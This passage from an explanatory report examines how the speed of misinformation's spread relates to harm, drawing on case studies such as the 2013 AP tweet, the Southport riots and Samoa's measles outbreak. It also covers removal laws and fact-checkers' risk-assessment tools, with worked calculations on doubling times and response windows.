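| False posts removed | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Spread of false posts prevented | 64% | 13% |
| True posts removed by mistake | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Spread of true posts prevented | 16% | 0.3% |

The quick review prevents nearly five times as much spread of false posts, but it also removes ten times as many true ones. Which review is better depends on how much harm the false posts could do and how easily the platform can restore the true ones.

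Faster notes involve a similar trade-off. Laprevotte's rule would show some of its extra notes before X makes its final decision on them, and 34% of these early notes would no longer qualify on the evidence available at the time of that decision. Random samples of users also rated the extra notes slightly less helpful than the notes X displays now.

If X used the new rule alongside its current system, coordinated groups would find it harder to block a note but easier to get one displayed. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted displayed, up from 4.0%. A misleading note harms free expression less than wrongly removing a post does, since people can still read the post, but it could discredit a true post.

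Governments have set deadlines to make platforms remove illegal content faster. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave them 24 hours for "obviously illegal" content and seven days for other illegal content. France passed a similar law, the Loi Avia, but its Constitutional Council struck it down. Truong and colleagues explain that it is often unclear whether content is illegal, and that the French deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Platforms that face fines for missing a deadline also have a reason to remove lawful posts when in doubt.

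The EU's Digital Services Act sets no general time limit for removing illegal content. It requires platforms to remove such content "expeditiously", which gives them more time for difficult cases but makes it harder to say when they are too slow.

A deadline that starts when someone reports a post doesn't limit how long the post circulates before the report. According to Truong and colleagues, platforms' 2024 transparency reports give median reaction times of less than 24 hours after a notification. Much of the long delay in their audit therefore probably came before anyone had flagged the content. A 24-hour limit can also be too long. If a post has a half-life of 6.25 hours, a platform that used the full 24 hours would prevent only 7% of its spread, even if somebody reported the post as soon as it appeared.

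These laws cover illegal content, but many false claims are legal. Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. For other false posts, a platform has to choose among weaker responses, such as notes or reduced distribution.

Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal content, and limit the visibility of doubtful posts while they review them. A platform can lift the limit if the post turns out to be lawful, so a mistaken limit does less harm than a wrongful removal. But it still does harm when the information is urgent. An accurate wildfire warning may be useless to people nearby if the platform holds it back for even an hour.

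## Why does speed matter for harm, apart from reach?

If two false posts reach the same number of people, the faster one tends to do more harm when people act before a correction arrives, can't undo what they did, or act in large numbers at once. But plenty of harm doesn't depend on speed. A misleading headline that puts people off a vaccine over several months may do more damage than a false report that frightens investors for ten minutes.

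### Acting before the correction

Suppose a correction appears when a post is *T* hours old, reaches everyone who has seen the post, and convinces them all. People who wait *a* hours between seeing the post and acting on it will act too early only if they saw it before *T* − *a*. If *N* people see the post in the end, and *F*(*t*) is the fraction who have seen it by age *t*, the number who act too early is:

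*N* × *F*(*T* − *a*)

The table compares two posts that each reach 10,000 people, all of whom would act on the claim. New viewers arrive at a rate that falls exponentially from the start, with a half-life of one hour for one post and 24 hours for the other. The correction comes after six hours.

| Time between seeing the post and acting | People who act too early, fast post | People who act too early, slow post |
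|---|---|---|
| None | 9,844 | 1,591 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 285 |
| 6 hours or more | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, speed makes no difference because everyone gets the correction in time. It also makes no difference if nobody ever corrects the claim, since all 10,000 people then act on it however fast it spreads. This argument that speed matters applies only when a correction is coming and people act before it arrives.

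A late correction can still help if people can reverse what they did. A voter who goes home at noon because of a false notice that the polling station has closed can still go back and vote if the correction arrives at three o'clock, but not if it arrives after the polls close.

### Acting at the same time

Some damage depends on how many people act at once. A crowd can overwhelm the police, and a rush of sellers can outnumber the buyers. If a claim persuades *v* people per hour, and each stays ready to act for *w* hours, about *v* × *w* people are ready at any moment.

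Suppose a false rumour makes 10,000 people angry enough to join a crowd, but each person's anger lasts only five hours. If the rumour spreads to them steadily over 10 hours, about 5,000 will be angry at the same time. If it takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, only 50 will be. A police force that can control a crowd of 500 would cope if the rumour spread at the slower speed, but not at the faster one.

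The difference disappears when the effect lasts longer than the spread. If the same 10,000 people decide against a vaccine and don't reconsider for a year, all of them will be unvaccinated after six weeks, whichever way the claim spread.

### The false White House tweet of April 23, 2013

Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The times below are in US Eastern time and come from Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013), Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the AP's statement (2013), and ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

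| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07:50 p.m. | The false tweet appears |
| About 1:08:05 | The first high-frequency trading firms react |
| About 1:10 | The Dow Jones index hits bottom, down from 14,697 to 14,554 |
| 1:12 | The AP announces that the tweet is false |
| 1:18 | The Dow has recovered all its losses |
| About 1:23 | Twitter suspends the account |

The AP corrected the claim in about four minutes, compared with a median of about 18 hours for a Community Note, but this was still too late because the fall had taken two minutes. Traders also acted almost simultaneously. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Gandel that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

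The third condition, that people can't undo what they did, applies only in part. The 1% fall wiped out about $134 billion of market value, or $136.5 billion according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, but this paper loss lasted ten minutes. Anyone who sold near the bottom and bought back later lost real money, much of it to whoever had bought from them. Hunsader described the result as "a lot of paper cuts", meaning many small losses.

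The evidence that the tweet triggered the fall is good. The market had been rising on strong company earnings, prices began to fall within seconds of the tweet, and they recovered once the report was known to be false. It is less clear why such a brief scare caused such a large fall. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that one tweet can't explain the size of the fall unless traders were also reacting to one another.

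Experts disagreed about who sold first. Hunsader thought humans did, and that trading software then joined in. He reasoned that an algorithm that read the tweet would have responded in milliseconds, not 15 seconds. Other market professionals quoted by Dawn thought the selling was too fast for humans, or that experienced investors would have waited for a second source. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* points out that such causal claims are hard to check because the algorithms were proprietary.

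The tweet's total reach had little to do with the damage. ABC News counted about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before the suspension, so many of them may have come after prices had reached their lowest point. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* reports that the 4,000 retweets came in less than a minute. On either account, a modest number of retweets was enough because the claim reached people and machines that could sell immediately.

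US prosecutors later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the tweet to one of the conspirators.

### The false name after the Southport attack, 2024

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered children at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Riots followed in many parts of the country. The timeline comes mainly from a parliamentary inquiry report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025).

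| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 11:47 a.m. | The committee's timeline begins with the attack |
| July 29, within hours | Posts falsely name the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and describe him as a Muslim asylum seeker |
| July 30 | Police say that the name is wrong |
| July 30, evening | Violence begins in Southport |
| July 31, evening | Violence breaks out at a Holiday Inn hotel, and there is disorder at a protest in Aldershot |
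| August 5 | Meta designates the riots as a crisis under its own policy |
| August 9 | False or unfounded claims about the attacker have had 155 million impressions on X since July 29 |

The violence was simultaneous, and much of the damage was irreversible. More than 300 police officers were injured, and the policing cost an estimated £28 million, according to Talk With Rattan's *UK Laws Are Not Fit for Social Media Age* (2025).

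It is harder to show that people acted before a correction. The police rejected the false name on the day of the first riot, and riots elsewhere went on for days, so a correction already existed when many people took part. But the correction was incomplete, because the law barred the police from naming a suspect under 18, and prosecutors gave them inconsistent advice on whether they could confirm that he was not Muslim. The Independent reports that the public had to wait several days for his real name.

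The BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* traced much of the false belief that the attacker was a migrant to one post by a local man. Millions of people saw the post before the first riot, even though the original was deleted.

The larger figures are less useful for judging speed. The 155 million impressions cover 12 days, most of them after the riots had begun, and include repeat views. The committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name. This figure is the total number of followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, whether or not they saw it, and is more than 20 times the UK's population.

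### What the false claim caused in Southport

The committee concluded that online activity "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". Besides the false name, that activity included anti-Muslim and anti-migrant posts, calls for violence, and the private Telegram and WhatsApp groups that people used to organise. Several witnesses warned the committee against blaming social media alone, and one compared X to a carrier pigeon that had merely delivered the message.

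The choice of targets is some evidence that the false claim mattered. Rioters attacked mosques and migrants, and only the claim linked these targets to the murders. But hostility to Muslims and migrants already existed, and the murders could have provoked violence without the claim. The claim probably helped to direct the anger and may have brought more people onto the streets, but nobody has measured how many.

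We also don't know whether faster information would have prevented the riots. The Home Affairs Committee found in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) that the lack of official information left a vacuum for misinformation to fill. But according to Talk With Rattan, the committee also said it was impossible to determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder. In *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, Manzi and Rose (2025) write only that platforms' slowness "may have" contributed significantly to the violence.

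The platforms responded at different speeds. TikTok removed the name from its search suggestions on the evening it appeared there, but didn't remove it from search results until the next day. On X, the name appeared in the UK's trending topics. A campaign group examined 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts during the unrest and found Community Notes on only 0.1% of them.

A separate public inquiry is examining the attack itself. Its first report looks closely at the violent material the attacker viewed online beforehand, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*. This material may help explain the murders, but it is not evidence about what caused the riots.

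### Samoa's measles outbreak, 2018–2019

Far more people died in a case that developed over 14 months. *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* summarises the case as background to its own research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Two children die after nurses mistakenly mix the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water |
| Following months | Campaigners on Facebook discourage vaccination, and measles coverage falls to 31% |
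| September 2019 | An outbreak begins that causes more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people |
| Afterwards | The authorities vaccinate 95% of eligible people, and the outbreak ends |

Parents had months to hear a correction and change their minds, so a difference of a few hours or days in how quickly the posts spread would hardly have mattered. The harm depended more on how many children were unvaccinated when the virus arrived. Each of them stayed at risk until they were vaccinated, which is the long-lasting effect in the earlier vaccine example. For over a year, parents could still reverse the decision not to vaccinate, but once the virus arrived, it was suddenly too late for some families.

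The evidence that misinformation caused the fall in coverage is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Two children had died after a vaccination, so parents could have lost trust in the vaccine or the nurses without seeing anything false. The paper doesn't compare families who saw the Facebook posts with families who didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the deaths.

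### Misleading headlines with a huge audience

A 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand suggests that reach matters much more than whether a claim is outright false. The study examined which Facebook content had done most to put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was bad for health discouraged people most.

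The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that many people saw on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout. They then combined the number of people who had seen each link with its predicted effect on each viewer:

impact = people who saw it × effect per person

Content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did the most harm per view, but it received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged content that cast doubt on vaccines did 46 times as much harm in total. The most-viewed link got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged content combined. It was a mainstream news article about a doctor who had died two weeks after being vaccinated. Although the article reported that the cause of death was uncertain, its headline implied that the vaccine was to blame.

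The formula has no term for time, so a view in January counts the same as a view in March. The study therefore shows that reach can outweigh falsity, but it can't show that slow or repeated exposure caused the harm. The headline about the doctor may have received most of its views within days. Speed probably mattered less here, though, because people had weeks to decide about the vaccine and nobody was about to correct most of the unflagged headlines.

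The total harm is also uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen this content. The estimate holds only if people's survey answers matched what they later did. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that in experiments misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions. The two findings are compatible because a small effect on each person can add up to a large total when hundreds of millions of people are exposed.

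### Stories that come back

A correction that misses a claim's first peak may still be in time for its second. In *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025) tracked 123 stories across about 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. They counted a day as a peak if it had more tweets about the story than any other day in the week before or after, and at least 10% as many as the story's busiest day.

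Stories lasted a median of 145 days and had 3.1 peaks on average. 49% of stories peaked only once, but a few kept returning, one of them with 31 peaks, which raised the average. On average, 43% of a story's tweets came on its busiest day, so a fact-checker who missed that day would have missed a large share of the tweets, but usually not most of them.

Ambiguous stories, which fact-checkers had rated "mostly false", "mixed" or "mostly true", were the most likely to return. They had more peaks than true or false stories, and this result held up across many checks. The evidence that false stories returned more often than true ones was weaker and disappeared in several checks. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation, so a story's rating is a poor guide to whether it will return. The study also left out stories with fewer than 3,000 tweets, which may rarely return.

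Stories that return matter partly because people tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Kauk and colleagues did not measure belief, but if the effect applies to these stories, three small peaks over five months could do more to convince people than one large peak that reached the same people.

### Are the most widely shared posts the most harmful?

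An assessment based on speed or sharing could also pick out the wrong posts. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 13,732 misleading tweets on Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. Note writers had marked whether each tweet was easy to believe and whether it might cause considerable harm. After adjusting for the tone of the tweet and its author's account, tweets marked as believable got 217% more retweets than the others, and those marked as potentially harmful got 41% fewer.

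They conclude that the most viral misleading posts are often not the ones that most threaten public safety. This is plausible, but the gap in retweets is much smaller before adjustment. Tweets that note writers marked as harmful averaged 1,607 retweets, 12% fewer than the 1,832 for the others. Because about three-quarters of the tweets were marked as harmful, those tweets still received roughly 72% of all the retweets.

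The ratings also measure the harm volunteers expected, not harm that happened. When seven other people rated 150 of the tweets for harmfulness on a five-point scale, the ones marked harmful averaged 3.50 and the rest 3.02, only 0.48 points apart. The study counted retweets without timing them, so a harmful post could have had fewer retweets but gained them sooner.

Speed and reach are sometimes poor guides to harm. Holt and Cooper (2024), in *Conspiracy theories matter, but not all are meaningful*, argue that analysts should look at who believes a claim and whom it targets. Their main example is the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced. Until fairly recently it circulated mostly in white supremacist forums, yet some of its followers have killed hundreds of people. They also note that a schoolteacher has far less protection from an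 angry audience than a president does, so a claim with a small audience can be more dangerous if it names an ordinary person.

### Which harms depend on speed

The table sorts the main kinds of harm by the conditions above. The evidence is best for panic selling, where the 2013 tweet provides timings to the second. The other rows rely more on judgement.

| Harm | Usual time before people act | Can they undo it? | What matters most |
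|---|---|---|---|
| Panic selling | Seconds or minutes | Partly | Speed |
| Missing a vote because of a false notice on election day | Hours | Only until the polls close | Speed |
| Rioting | Hours or days | No | Speed at first, then persistence |
| Refusing a vaccine | Weeks or months | Yes, until infection | Reach and persistence |
| Believing a claim after seeing it repeatedly | Varies | Often with difficulty | Persistence |
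| Violence by followers of a fringe theory | Varies | No | Who the audience is |

How much speed matters for the same claim can change with circumstances. If someone posts the wrong location for a polling station three months before an election, officials have time to correct it, and the number of voters who never see the correction matters more than how fast the post spreads. On the morning of the election, a few hours could determine how many people lose their vote. A false claim about a vaccine also becomes more urgent once an outbreak has begun, because parents who delay by even a week may not get another chance.

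## How do risk assessments take speed into account?

Most tools for assessing false claims cover how many people a claim has reached or could reach, but few cover how quickly it is spreading. Some business risk managers rate speed separately, and British and European rules now mention it, but neither the ratings nor the rules provide a ready way to measure it for a social media post.

### Adding speed to likelihood and severity

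Risk assessors usually rate how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, then multiply the two ratings. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012) explains this method. It is guidance written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a US group of accounting and auditing bodies, and it uses ratings from 1 to 5, so the highest possible score is 25.

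Curtis and Carey argue that these two ratings leave out how quickly an event could hurt an organisation. They suggest also rating the event's speed of onset, which is the time between the event and its first effects on the organisation. A rating of 5 means little or no warning, 4 means a few days to a few weeks, 3 means a few months, and 1 means a year or more.

In their sample list of company risks, a breach of US law on bribing foreign officials rates 4.0 for both impact and likelihood, which gives a score of 16.0. A wave of mergers among suppliers rates 3.8 for impact and 4.2 for likelihood, which gives 15.96. The scores are almost identical, but the bribery case has the highest rating for speed and the mergers have the lowest. A company could prepare for the mergers over a year, but it would need a plan for the bribery case before anything happened.

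Curtis and Carey have an organisation rank its risks by likelihood and impact first, then adjust the order for speed and other considerations, rather than multiply by speed. They warn that the ratings are labels, unsuitable for arithmetic, although some organisations multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. On their likelihood scale, for example, an event rated 5 happens at least once every two years, and one rated 1 happens at most once a century. The first is at least 50 times as frequent, but its rating is only five times as high.

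The speed scale would need changes before anyone could use it for social media. Its top two steps cover everything from an instant to a few weeks, so nearly every false post would get a 4 or a 5. Speed of onset also differs from acceleration. The false White House tweet did its damage within about two minutes, while another claim might circulate for weeks before it picks up speed.

NC State's *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (2015) includes velocity, persistence and preparedness among the things an organisation can rate, but the standard formulas it lists combine only likelihood, impact and preparedness. Georgetown University's own guide, *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity*, covers velocity as well as impact and likelihood.

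More recent COSO guidance is more critical of multiplying likelihood by impact. Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026), in *From Guidance to Action*, argue that the result approximates the average loss, while many important decisions depend on extreme outcomes and on how fast conditions could change. They also describe managers negotiating their ratings down because nobody wants to be responsible for a high score. They recommend comparing risks by the range of possible outcomes, how fast conditions could change and the disruption to the organisation's goals. This advice comes from a survey and interviews with risk managers, so it reflects their experience and doesn't show that following it improves organisations' decisions.

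### What tools for judging false claims ask about spread

Fact-checkers and researchers have developed their own tools for deciding which false claims deserve attention. Five of them take quite different approaches to spread:

- **FABLE** is a questionnaire for fact-checkers. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, developed it with the help of interviews with 23 fact-checkers from 15 countries. The name stands for fragmentation (of society), actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness.
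- **The ten factors** of Starbird and colleagues come from the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of US researchers. Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *Rumor Risk Assessment for Crisis Communicators*, set them out as a short list of questions.
- **Full Fact's criteria** apply to whole incidents, such as a terrorist attack or an election. Full Fact's *A framework for misinformation crises* (2020) lists eight of them, including gravity, scale and novelty. Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity.
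- **EU DisinfoLab's index** gives a false claim a score from 0 to 1. Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) revised the original 2022 version to cover AI-generated content and coordinated accounts.
- **The harms model** in Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, asks whether a claim could cause a specific harm, such as violence or damage to health.

| Tool | Main questions about spread | What it mostly measures | Testing |
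|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | Do the people spreading the claim have a large following? Have they spread doubtful claims before? | Expected reach | Feedback from four experts |
| Ten factors | Is the rumour new, emotional and easy to join in with? Has it reached large accounts or other communities? | Expected reach and speed, without figures | No test reported |
| Full Fact's criteria | How many people is it reaching? Is the reach growing? Is it reaching new groups? | Current reach and its direction | A draft for comment |
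| EU DisinfoLab's index | How many views, shares and reactions does it have? How many platforms and languages is it in? | Current spread | No test reported |
| Cunliffe-Jones's model | Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? | Current number of believers | Trials since 2024, with forecasts still to be compared with outcomes |

None of the five has a main question about a rate, such as new views per hour. But most of the fact-checkers whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed said that tools showing the number of viewers and the speed of sharing were useful. One wanted to know whether a claim was starting to go viral, had passed its peak or had already faded, which is a question about acceleration.

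FABLE covers time in another way, through its actionability questions, which ask whether a message calls for action and whether it gives dates or times. A message telling people to stock up before a shop closes would get attention even if it was spreading slowly, because people might act on it at once. The questionnaire produces no overall score, and one of the four experts who gave feedback in the final round advised against adding up the five parts. Sehat and colleagues say that this round was not robust validation.

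The ten factors come closest to acceleration potential because an analyst can use them before there is much data. Election officials can use a separate version before a rumour exists. One of its questions is whether there will be a long wait between the close of polls and the results, when people will be looking for information. Starbird and colleagues point out that a rumour starting among small accounts may take longer to spread widely, which leaves time for a correction. But the framework doesn't weight the factors, so two analysts could give the same answers and still disagree about which rumour is more urgent.

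Full Fact's question about whether reach is growing needs more precise wording to measure speed. Reach is a running total, so the answer would be "yes" for almost every active claim. Asking whether the claim reached more new people this hour than last hour would separate claims that are accelerating from those that are slowing down. Two of Full Fact's other criteria involve time: how long an incident will last and whether there is time to plan.

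EU DisinfoLab's index gives no points for up to 10,000 views and the maximum of three points for more than a million. It sets no time limit, so a million views in an hour score the same as a million in a year. The index is also of little use for assessing new claims. Suppose an unknown account posts on X, in one language, that polling stations are closing early and people should go now. The post has 5,000 views and 500 shares and reactions. It scores zero on every indicator. The call to action adds nothing because the index multiplies it by the points for engagement, which are still zero. If the post's views doubled every 20 minutes, they would pass a million in about two and a half hours.

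Miguel Serrano and colleagues scale all eight indicators to the same maximum to avoid imposing weights, but weighting them equally is still a choice. A mention in one mainstream media outlet adds 0.125 to the final score, as much as more than a million views. In the paper, they do not test whether claims with higher scores go on to do more harm.

Cunliffe-Jones instead asks how many people would have to believe a claim for it to cause a particular harm. Thousands of Americans believed the 2016 "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a child abuse ring at a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A damaging consumer boycott, by contrast, would take thousands of people. The next step in the model is to assess whether believers are able and motivated to act on the claim.

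The model draws on a study of 250 inaccurate claims, and fact-checkers have tried it in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the 2024 trial concluded that it could help fact-checkers focus on urgent claims. This evidence is better than the evidence for the other tools, but it concerns the model's usefulness more than its accuracy. Cunliffe-Jones, who created the model, says researchers still need to check whether different users reach the same answers and whether the predicted harms occur.

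### Legal duties to consider speed

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content (in the part on *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*). The assessment must take into account the service's algorithms and "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated". A service must also assess the effects of any significant change to its design or operation before making it. This requirement probably applies to a new recommendation system that spreads posts faster.

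The UK's Online Safety Act duty to assess the risk of illegal content is in force, but it doesn't cover legal misinformation. *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026), from the UK regulator Ofcom, gives new services three months to complete an assessment. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* includes tables for setting the level of risk.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year. They must analyse how "rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content, or of content that breaks their own rules, affects those risks. The clause covers a false but legal post only if the platform's rules ban it, so a platform that drops its misinformation policy narrows the clause's scope. The platform must still assess effects on elections, public debate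 and public health.

Both laws concern how quickly a service can spread content in general, whereas a fact-checker needs to know how quickly one claim is spreading now. Neither clause specifies a unit, a period or a threshold. A platform could therefore discuss speed by describing its sharing buttons and recommendation system, without giving any measurements.

The removal figures that platforms publish don't fill this gap, because YouTube's include views but not times, and TikTok's include only times. A platform could report both, for example by giving the share of removed posts that had passed 10,000 views within six hours.

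The EU's code for general-purpose AI separates speed from reach most clearly, although it applies to AI models and not to social media posts. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach. Another is "high velocity", meaning that the risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". Like acceleration potential, this definition compares the speed of the problem with the speed of the response. The list also includes harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, another condition that makes fast spread more dangerous.

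The characteristics help companies identify risks but don't come with scores. The code lists false content as an example of a risk and a model's tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of risk, so misinformation can enter the assessment in more than one way. The European Commission says this chapter of the code is relevant only to a few providers of the most advanced models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission begins enforcement on August 2, 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025.

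### How response time changes the ranking

A simple calculation shows what an assessment can miss if it looks only at current reach. If a claim has reached *N* people, doubles every *D* hours and will get a response in *T* hours, the number of people it will have reached by then is:

*N* × 2^(*T*/*D*)

Suppose fact-checkers can respond in 18 hours, about as long as a typical Community Note takes. They are choosing between two claims that would be equally harmful to each person who sees them.

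| | Claim E | Claim F |
|---|---|---|
| People reached so far | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Doubling time | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Doublings before the response | 6 | 2 |
| Growth before the response | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| People reached when the response arrives | 64,000 | 40,000 |

Claim F has now reached ten times as many people as claim E, so a ranking by current reach puts F first. But by the time of the response, E will have reached 60% more people than F.

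The ranking of the two claims also depends on the response time. If the response took six hours, E would have reached 4,000 people and F about 15,900. E overtakes F after about 15 hours. A platform that can act within an hour and a fact-checking team that needs a day could therefore both be right to rank the claims differently.

The calculation assumes that each claim keeps doubling at the same pace, but growth slows as a claim runs out of new people to reach.

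Suppose instead that E interests a community of 20,000 people and F interests one of 200,000, and that each has reached 5% of its potential audience. Growth starts at almost the same pace as before, then slows in proportion to the share of the audience already reached.

| | Claim E | Claim F |
|---|---|---|
| Potential audience | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| People reached after 18 hours | 15,400 | 34,800 |
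| People still to reach | 4,600 | 165,200 |

Claim F now stays ahead. More importantly, a correction after 18 hours could reach 165,200 people before they saw claim F, but only 4,600 before they saw claim E. If the team can't work any faster, it should check F, even though E is growing more quickly. Any useful response to E would probably have to be quicker, such as a temporary limit on recommendations.

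The estimate of doubling time may also be wrong. Suppose a claim gets 10 shares in one three-hour period and 20 in the next, which suggests that it doubles every three hours and will grow 64-fold in 18 hours. If shares arrive independently, typical random error in those counts could put the forecast anywhere from 6-fold to about 650-fold. With 1,000 and 2,000 shares, the range narrows to about 51-fold to 81-fold. Bursts of sharing would widen both ranges.

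The example also assumes that both claims are equally harmful, which is often its least realistic assumption. Sehat and colleagues contrast a hoax about a celebrity's death with a false claim that toxic seeds protect people from COVID-19. Suppose E is the hoax and one in 100,000 viewers does something harmful because of it, while F is the seed claim and one in 1,000 viewers eats the seeds because of it. With the reach figures from the first table, E would cause less than one harmful act and F would cause 40. E would have to reach 4 million people to cause as many.

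### Should speed have its own score?

The best reason to record speed separately is that it affects how to respond. Of two claims that are equally serious overall, one may need a temporary limit within the hour while the other can wait for a careful fact-check. A single total would hide that difference, as it did with the bribery case and the supplier mergers. Curtis and Carey also recommend knowing the speed of onset when planning a response.

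Separate figures also show what an assessor has assumed. If an assessor ranks a claim highly because they expect its reach to double every three hours, colleagues can check three hours later whether it did, which they couldn't do with only a combined score of 0.62.

A separate speed score is hardest to justify when an assessor adds it to a forecast of reach. The 64,000 people in the first table already reflect claim E's short doubling time, so extra points for speed would count it twice. A speed score could also push fast-spreading but harmless claims to the top of the list, and coordinated accounts could exploit it to make a trivial claim look urgent. Because few posts spread widely, many high scores would be false alarms.

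Acting early also has a drawback. Some of the fact-checkers whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed would hold off on claims with little reach, because a fact-check could draw more attention to those claims. They might therefore leave alone a claim that has only just begun to spread faster. They could research it privately and publish only if its reach keeps growing.

A more useful figure than a speed score from 1 to 5 is the number of hours left before harm becomes likely. This can be worked out by combining the number of believers that Cunliffe-Jones asks about with the doubling time. If *B* people believe a claim now and a harm requires *M* believers, the time left is:

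*D* × log₂(*M*/*B*)

Suppose one in ten viewers of each claim in the first table believes it, and that each claim could cause a boycott if 10,000 people believed it. Claim E has 100 believers and would reach the threshold in about 20 hours. Claim F has 1,000 and would take about 30 hours. An 18-hour response would be in time for both, but with only two hours to spare for E, so the team should start with E. This estimate is useful because the team can compare it directly with its own response time, but it has the same weaknesses as any forecast based on doubling, and the number of believers needed is usually a guess.

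The estimate also needs updating as new data arrive. Luttenton and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a few events that would trigger a reassessment, and assigning someone to watch for them. For a false claim, these might be a share by an account with more than a million followers, the claim's first appearance on another platform, or a doubling of its hourly views from one hour to the next, subject to a minimum count.

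Assessors can't estimate how much time is left before some harms occur. A single believer can carry out an attack like the one on the pizza restaurant, so a claim that names a possible target may need attention even when few people have seen it and it is spreading slowly.
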